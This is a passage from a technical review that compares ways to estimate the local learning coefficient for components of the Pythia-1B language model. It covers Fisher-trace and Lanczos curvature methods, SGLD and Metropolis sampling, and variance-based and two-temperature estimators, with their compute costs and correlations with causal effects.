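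What it loses is the count of constrained directions. Doubling every curvature doubles the trace but leaves λ unchanged.

The trace also depends on the units used for the weights. Ji and colleagues measured each weight relative to the typical size of the weights in its matrix at the end of training. For seven components, they also used the typical size at the current checkpoint. The table gives half the trace for two of these components.

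| Component | Weight size used as the unit | Step 0 | Step 512 | Step 8,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head, layer 7 | final | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| Attention head, layer 7 | current | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.050 |
| Feed-forward block, layer 2 | final | 2.801 | 1.395 | 0.204 | 0.506 |
| Feed-forward block, layer 2 | current | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.123 | 0.506 |

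The feed-forward block ends at less than a fifth of its starting value in the final units, but at four times its starting value in the current units. Ji and colleagues prefer the final units because a given displacement corresponds to the same change of weights at every checkpoint. This is reasonable, but the shape of the curve still depends on the choice of units.

A component's trace can also change because weights elsewhere in the model changed. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from the next. The trace of most components rises late in training, and they used the hybrids to attribute this rise to changes in the layers that feed the component. Changes in the component's own weights alone would have lowered its trace.

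### The whole spectrum from a few products

Lanczos quadrature uses the same matrix products to recover the count as well. It summarizes F in a small matrix whose eigenvalues represent the full range of curvatures:

1. Start from a random vector v₁ of length one and compute Fv₁.
2. Record v₁ᵀFv₁. Subtract from Fv₁ its part along v₁, record the length of the remainder, and rescale the remainder to length one to get v₂.
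3. Continue with v₂ in the same way, each time also subtracting the parts along all earlier vectors.
4. Put the recorded products on the diagonal of a small matrix and the recorded lengths next to the diagonal.
5. Compute the matrix's eigenvalues θₖ, and use the squared first entry of each eigenvector as a weight wₖ.

With c = nβ/γ, which Ji and colleagues write as τr², the estimate for a component with d parameters is

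λ̂ ≈ d · Σₖ wₖ · ½cθₖ/(1 + cθₖ)

averaged over several starting vectors. Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures 4 and 1, and v₁ points halfway between them. Two steps give a matrix with 2.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 beside it. Its eigenvalues are 4 and 1, each with weight ½, so the estimate is 0.65 at c = 1 and 0.99 at c = 100, close to the true λ of 1. The formula based on the trace would give 2.5 and 250.

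Once the small matrix has been computed, an estimate at another value of c takes almost no compute, whereas SGLD needs a new run. Ji and colleagues used four starting vectors and 32 steps for each of the 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. At c = 10⁶ on the final checkpoint, the results from the four starting vectors typically differed by 1.4%.

Precision does not determine which value to report. The next table applies the median ratios to a component with a half-trace of 0.05, which is typical of a head at the end of training.

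| c = nβ/γ | Estimate from the trace | Estimate from the spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 140 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 540 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 2,150 |

Beyond c = 10⁶ the count grows even faster, by factors of 6.7 and 8.4 over the next two tenfold increases in c. The spectrum shows this dependence at once, which a single SGLD run cannot do, but it gives no reason to prefer one row over another.

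### Is the spectrum cheaper than SGLD?

Estimating a spectrum with the Lanczos method takes about 13 times as much compute as estimating the local learning coefficient of one component with SGLD. The Lanczos runs used four vectors and 32 steps, which make 128 products, and each product used the full batch of 128 strings, each 128 tokens long. That comes to 2.1 million tokens, or about 2.5×10¹⁶ FLOP for a model with a billion parameters. The SGLD estimate used 330,000 tokens, or 2×10¹⁵ FLOP. The gap in running time is probably larger, because Ji and colleagues computed the spectra in 64-bit arithmetic, which many GPUs run more slowly than the 32-bit arithmetic used for the SGLD chains.

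Computing the spectra for all components and checkpoints takes about 5.6×10²⁰ FLOP, or 31% of the compute used to train the model. Storing the output of the layers below each component, as Ji and colleagues did, roughly halves this. The SGLD chains for the same components and task take 2.4% of the training compute, even without storing those outputs.

Thirteen SGLD runs take as much compute as one spectrum, so SGLD takes less compute only if one wants estimates at fewer than 13 settings. Requiring the chains to converge would also change the comparison, because the short SGLD chains did not converge.

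Computing only the trace with 64 directions, the number used for all components, still takes 1.3×10¹⁶ FLOP, six times as much as SGLD. Ten directions would match the SGLD compute. In a related check, averages over six random draws were within 20% of the Lanczos value in 81% of cases, which suggests an error of about 12% for ten directions. Using the same directions at every checkpoint, as Ji and colleagues did, should cancel part of this error in a training curve.

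Memory limits the method for whole models. Step 3 requires keeping all 32 vectors, which take 0.5 GB for an attention head in 64-bit numbers but 256 GB for all of Pythia-1B. If fewer vectors are stored, rounding errors make some eigenvalues appear several times. Estimating the trace takes less memory because it can discard each direction after use.

### What the curvature leaves out

Both measurements treat the loss as exactly quadratic. Ji and colleagues tested this approximation by sampling parameters from the Gaussian that the quadratic loss implies and computing the actual change in predictions at each sample. Across 33 components at 28 checkpoints, with c = 10⁴, the non-quadratic part changed the estimate by a median of 0.032%, and by less than 0.33% in 90% of cases.

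This is good evidence that curvature determines the estimate very close to the checkpoint, but the localization let each weight move by only about 1.25% of its typical size. At a fixed c, the leading correction grows with the square of that distance, so a spread of 10% would make it 64 times larger, or about 2%. In separate chains with a spread of 40%, the estimate for one feed-forward block at step 2,000 was 44% above its quadratic value, although such chains had left the region where the model's predictions are preserved.

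A tiny correction also does not rule out directions in which the loss grows like u⁴. Such a direction adds 1/4 to λ, but at a small spread it adds almost nothing to the estimate. Freezing the rest of the network can create such a direction. Ji and colleagues give the example of the loss (y + x²)², which has λ = 1/2 when both parameters can move. With y held at zero, the loss becomes x⁴, with λ = 1/4 and a Fisher information of zero at the minimum. A component-restricted measurement holds almost all parameters fixed, so curvature alone could miss these directions.

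### Curvature and causal effects

To replace λ̂ as a signal of development, the curvature measurements should change when a component's role changes. Ji and colleagues compared changes in the Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the effect of switching the component off, controlling for the checkpoint's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation across components was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation. When they compared levels instead of changes, the median was only 0.15.

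Much of the agreement reflects a trend that all components share. Each component's trace had a correlation of 0.50 with the median effect across all components, almost the same as with that component's own effect. The correlation with the effect of a randomly chosen other component was 0.26. The trace is therefore a better indicator of when the network as a whole becomes more sensitive than of which component is responsible.

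The count at c = 10⁶ is more specific. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with the component's own effect and at 0.13 with the median effect. This came mostly from components outside the bracket circuit, as described in the section on covering a training run.

A simple model shows why the trace might follow causal effects better than λ does. Let a parameter θ, trained to the value 1, set the mean of a prediction to sθ, with unit variance. Then λ is 1/2 for any positive s, but setting θ to zero has an effect of s²/2. A circuit component's causal effect can therefore grow while the number of constrained directions stays the same. The trace grows with the effect because it measures steepness, which λ does not. The correlation of 0.51 supports using the trace as a measurement in its own right, but only weakly supports using it as a substitute for the LLC.

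Switching off a component measures its causal effect directly and takes one forward pass over the batch, about 3×10¹³ FLOP, which is a sixtieth of the compute for the SGLD estimate. Ji and colleagues use the term "gain Fisher" for a measure of how fast the predictions change when the component's output is scaled slightly. It needs about four forward passes, and its changes correlated at 0.97 with changes in the causal effect. This is unsurprising, since switching off a component means scaling its output to zero.

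The substitutes also correlate less strongly with the bracket-distance probe than the SGLD estimates do. With similar controls, the correlation was 0.46 for the SGLD estimates, −0.23 for the trace and 0.09 for the count. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between SGLD and curvature to the growth of the loss beyond its quadratic part. Their direct measure of that growth close to the checkpoint had a correlation of 0.50 with the SGLD estimates but only 0.06 with the probe, so it does not explain why the SGLD estimates correlate with the probe.

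All these correlations over training come from one model and one artificial task. A second batch of bracket strings gave nearly the same result for the 33 components tested, so the choice of strings hardly matters. But the trace might not follow causal effects in another model or on ordinary text, where the two agreed much less at the final checkpoint.

### Metropolis-corrected chains

A Metropolis sampler keeps the idea of random draws but removes the error from finite steps. One version, which Ji and colleagues used on the final checkpoint, works as follows:

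1. Shrink the current displacement from the checkpoint slightly and add Gaussian noise, in proportions that would leave the localization's bell curve unchanged.
2. Compute the loss at the proposed setting on the whole dataset.
3. If the loss fell, accept the move. If it rose by Δ, accept with probability exp(−nβΔ).
4. After a rejection, count the old setting again as the next draw.

In the long run, the draws follow the intended distribution at any step size. However, step 2 needs the exact loss, because minibatch noise would lead to wrong acceptance decisions. The method therefore suits a fixed set of 128 strings much better than a large corpus.

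This version needs no gradients. With four chains of 768 steps, it took about 10¹⁷ FLOP per component. All 288 runs, which covered 144 components on both brackets and natural text, passed the convergence checks. However, nβ/γ was only 10, and at that value theory predicts that the estimate is almost proportional to the trace. The estimate and the trace ranked the components almost identically, with correlations of 0.997 and 0.999, and measuring the trace took only 32 products, a sixteenth of the compute.

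For higher inverse temperatures, the group used the gradient-guided chains described earlier, running four chains of 2,048 full-batch steps per target. Of the 630 matched pairs, 405 passed the check on the loss, and only 329 passed for every recorded quantity. Where the chains converged with tight localization, the estimate was again proportional to nβ, so the chains mostly confirmed a range where the trace is enough. No converged chain confirms the counts in the thousands at c = 10⁶.

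The table compares the compute for one component of Pythia-1B, calculated without storing the output of earlier layers.

| Measurement | Passes over the batch of 128 strings | FLOP | Relative to SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the component off | 1 forward | 3×10¹³ | 1/60 |
| SGLD, as run | equivalent of 20 gradients | 2×10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Fisher trace, 64 directions | 64 products | 1.3×10¹⁶ | 6 |
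| Lanczos spectrum | 128 products | 2.5×10¹⁶ | 13 |
| Metropolis without gradients | 3,072 forward | 1.0×10¹⁷ | 51 |
| Metropolis with gradients | 8,192 gradients | 8.1×10¹⁷ | 410 |

The last row is for a single setting. Covering the 15 settings in that experiment takes 480 times as much compute as the spectrum, which gives the quadratic part for all 15 settings.

### Using the variance of the loss

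Because nβ times the excess loss has variance λ as well as mean λ, λ can also be estimated as (nβ)² times the variance of the loss along the chain. Adding a constant to every loss leaves the variance unchanged, so the estimate doesn't depend on the loss at the checkpoint or on any error in it. Toru Imai proposed this estimator in 2019 and proved that it converges to the learning coefficient as the dataset grows.

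The variance requires many more draws than the mean for the same precision. With λ = 50 and 60 independent draws, its error is about 19%, compared with 2% for the mean. Reducing the error to 2% would take roughly 6,400 draws, and the ratio between the draws needed for the variance and for the mean grows with λ.

Minibatch noise also adds to the variance, and the factor (nβ)² magnifies it. If minibatch losses have a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise adds about 2 to the estimate at nβ = 30, but 13 million at nβ = 72,400. Cai (June 2026) corrects for this by evaluating each retained draw on N independent minibatches. The average of the N losses estimates the loss at that draw, and their scatter is used to estimate the noise variance left in the average. This noise variance is then subtracted from the variance between draws. The result is correct on average for that particular chain, even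 if the chain has not converged. The minibatches must be separate from those that move the sampler.

Cai first tested the correction with artificial noise on two losses whose λ is 1/2. With N = 64 and nβ = 10,000, the noise added 6.25 to the uncorrected estimate.

| Loss | Expected value | Uncorrected variance | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² | 0.554 (including step-size error) | 6.83 | 0.58 ± 0.04 |
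| u²v² | 0.425 (perfect sampler) | 6.68 | 0.43 ± 0.10 |

The correction worked in the larger test, which used the five digit-classifying networks described earlier, with five chains at each checkpoint. The corrected estimate averaged 1,385 at epoch 1, 180 at epoch 40 and 228 at epoch 100, while the uncorrected one fell throughout, from 3,084 to 801 and then 559. At epoch 40, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. In all five networks, the corrected estimate reached a minimum between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose by 28% to 39%.

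The late rise may not reflect the geometry that λ measures. On a purely linear slope, the variance estimate is as large as the standard one but positive instead of negative, so the variance method avoids negative values without removing the slope's influence. When Cai subtracted the linear part of the loss along each chain, the late rise remained in only two of the five networks. Loosening the localization eightfold in distance also raised the corrected estimate at epoch 40 from 65 to 840. The fall and rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localization strength, so the pattern is repeatable, but the values depend on the settings.

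At every step, the network test used 1,024 images for the gradient and N = 512 minibatches of 64 images for evaluation. Evaluation took about 11 times as much compute as moving the chain. Measuring only the draws kept after burn-in would reduce the evaluation compute. The 512 minibatches contain 32,768 images, more than half of the 60,000 in the standard training set, so evaluating the full set at each draw would have taken less than twice as much compute and left no minibatch noise to correct. The correction should be more useful for datasets too large to evaluate in full, but nobody has yet tested it on a language model.

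A simpler use of the variance takes almost no compute. Ji and colleagues show that, for a perfect sampler, the mean-based estimate minus the variance-based one equals the rate at which the mean-based estimate changes with the logarithm of nβ. If the two agree, the mean-based estimate no longer changes with nβ. In Pythia-1B, where the quadratic estimate grows roughly as (nβ)^0.6, the variance-based estimate would be only 40% of the mean-based one. At low nβ, where minibatch noise adds little, this comparison could be made from a chain's stored losses.

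### Combining two temperatures

Watanabe's older estimator avoids the checkpoint's loss by sampling at two inverse temperatures. The average loss at each should be an unknown floor plus λ/(nβ), so two averages determine both unknowns:

λ̂ = (E₁[L] − E₂[L]) / (1/(nβ)₁ − 1/(nβ)₂)

The local learning coefficient can be estimated from the average loss at two temperatures. If the average loss is 1.5 at nβ = 100 and 2.0 at nβ = 50, then λ̂ = (2.0 − 1.5)/(1/50 − 1/100) = 50, and the loss floor is 1.5 − 50/100 = 1.0. Each temperature needs its own set of chains, so this method takes at least twice the sampling compute of a single-temperature estimate. Imai's variance estimator is the limit as the two temperatures approach each other, and it needs only one set of chains.

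In *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, Takio and Suzuki (2025) compared both with their own method. They fitted a three-parameter mixture of two Poisson distributions to 750 observations from a single Poisson distribution. The true coefficient is 0.75. For Watanabe's method, the table gives the two values of β as multiples of 1/log n.

| Estimator | Average error | Standard deviation |
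|---|---|---|
| Watanabe, 1 and 1.5 | 0.027 | 0.23 |
| Watanabe, 1 and 5 | 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Watanabe, 1 and 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.08 |
| Imai | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| Takio and Suzuki | 0.008 | 0.07 |

Temperatures that are close together make the denominator small, which magnifies random errors, while temperatures far apart increase the bias. The standard deviations come from the published variances because three of the mean squared errors listed for Watanabe's method are inconsistent with those variances.

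Takio and Suzuki replace one of the two average losses with the loss of the averaged predictions. To compute it, they average the probability of each observation over the posterior draws at β = 1 and take the negative logarithm. This gave the smallest spread in their test. In a language model, this method would require sampling at an nβ equal to the number of examples, far above the values at which chains on Pythia-1B already failed to converge.

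These estimators were also designed for the coefficient of a whole model, without a pull towards a checkpoint. Adding the pull is easy, but the two-temperature formula assumes that λ is the same at both temperatures. For the components of Pythia-1B, where the estimate keeps growing with nβ, the result would depend on the two temperatures chosen.
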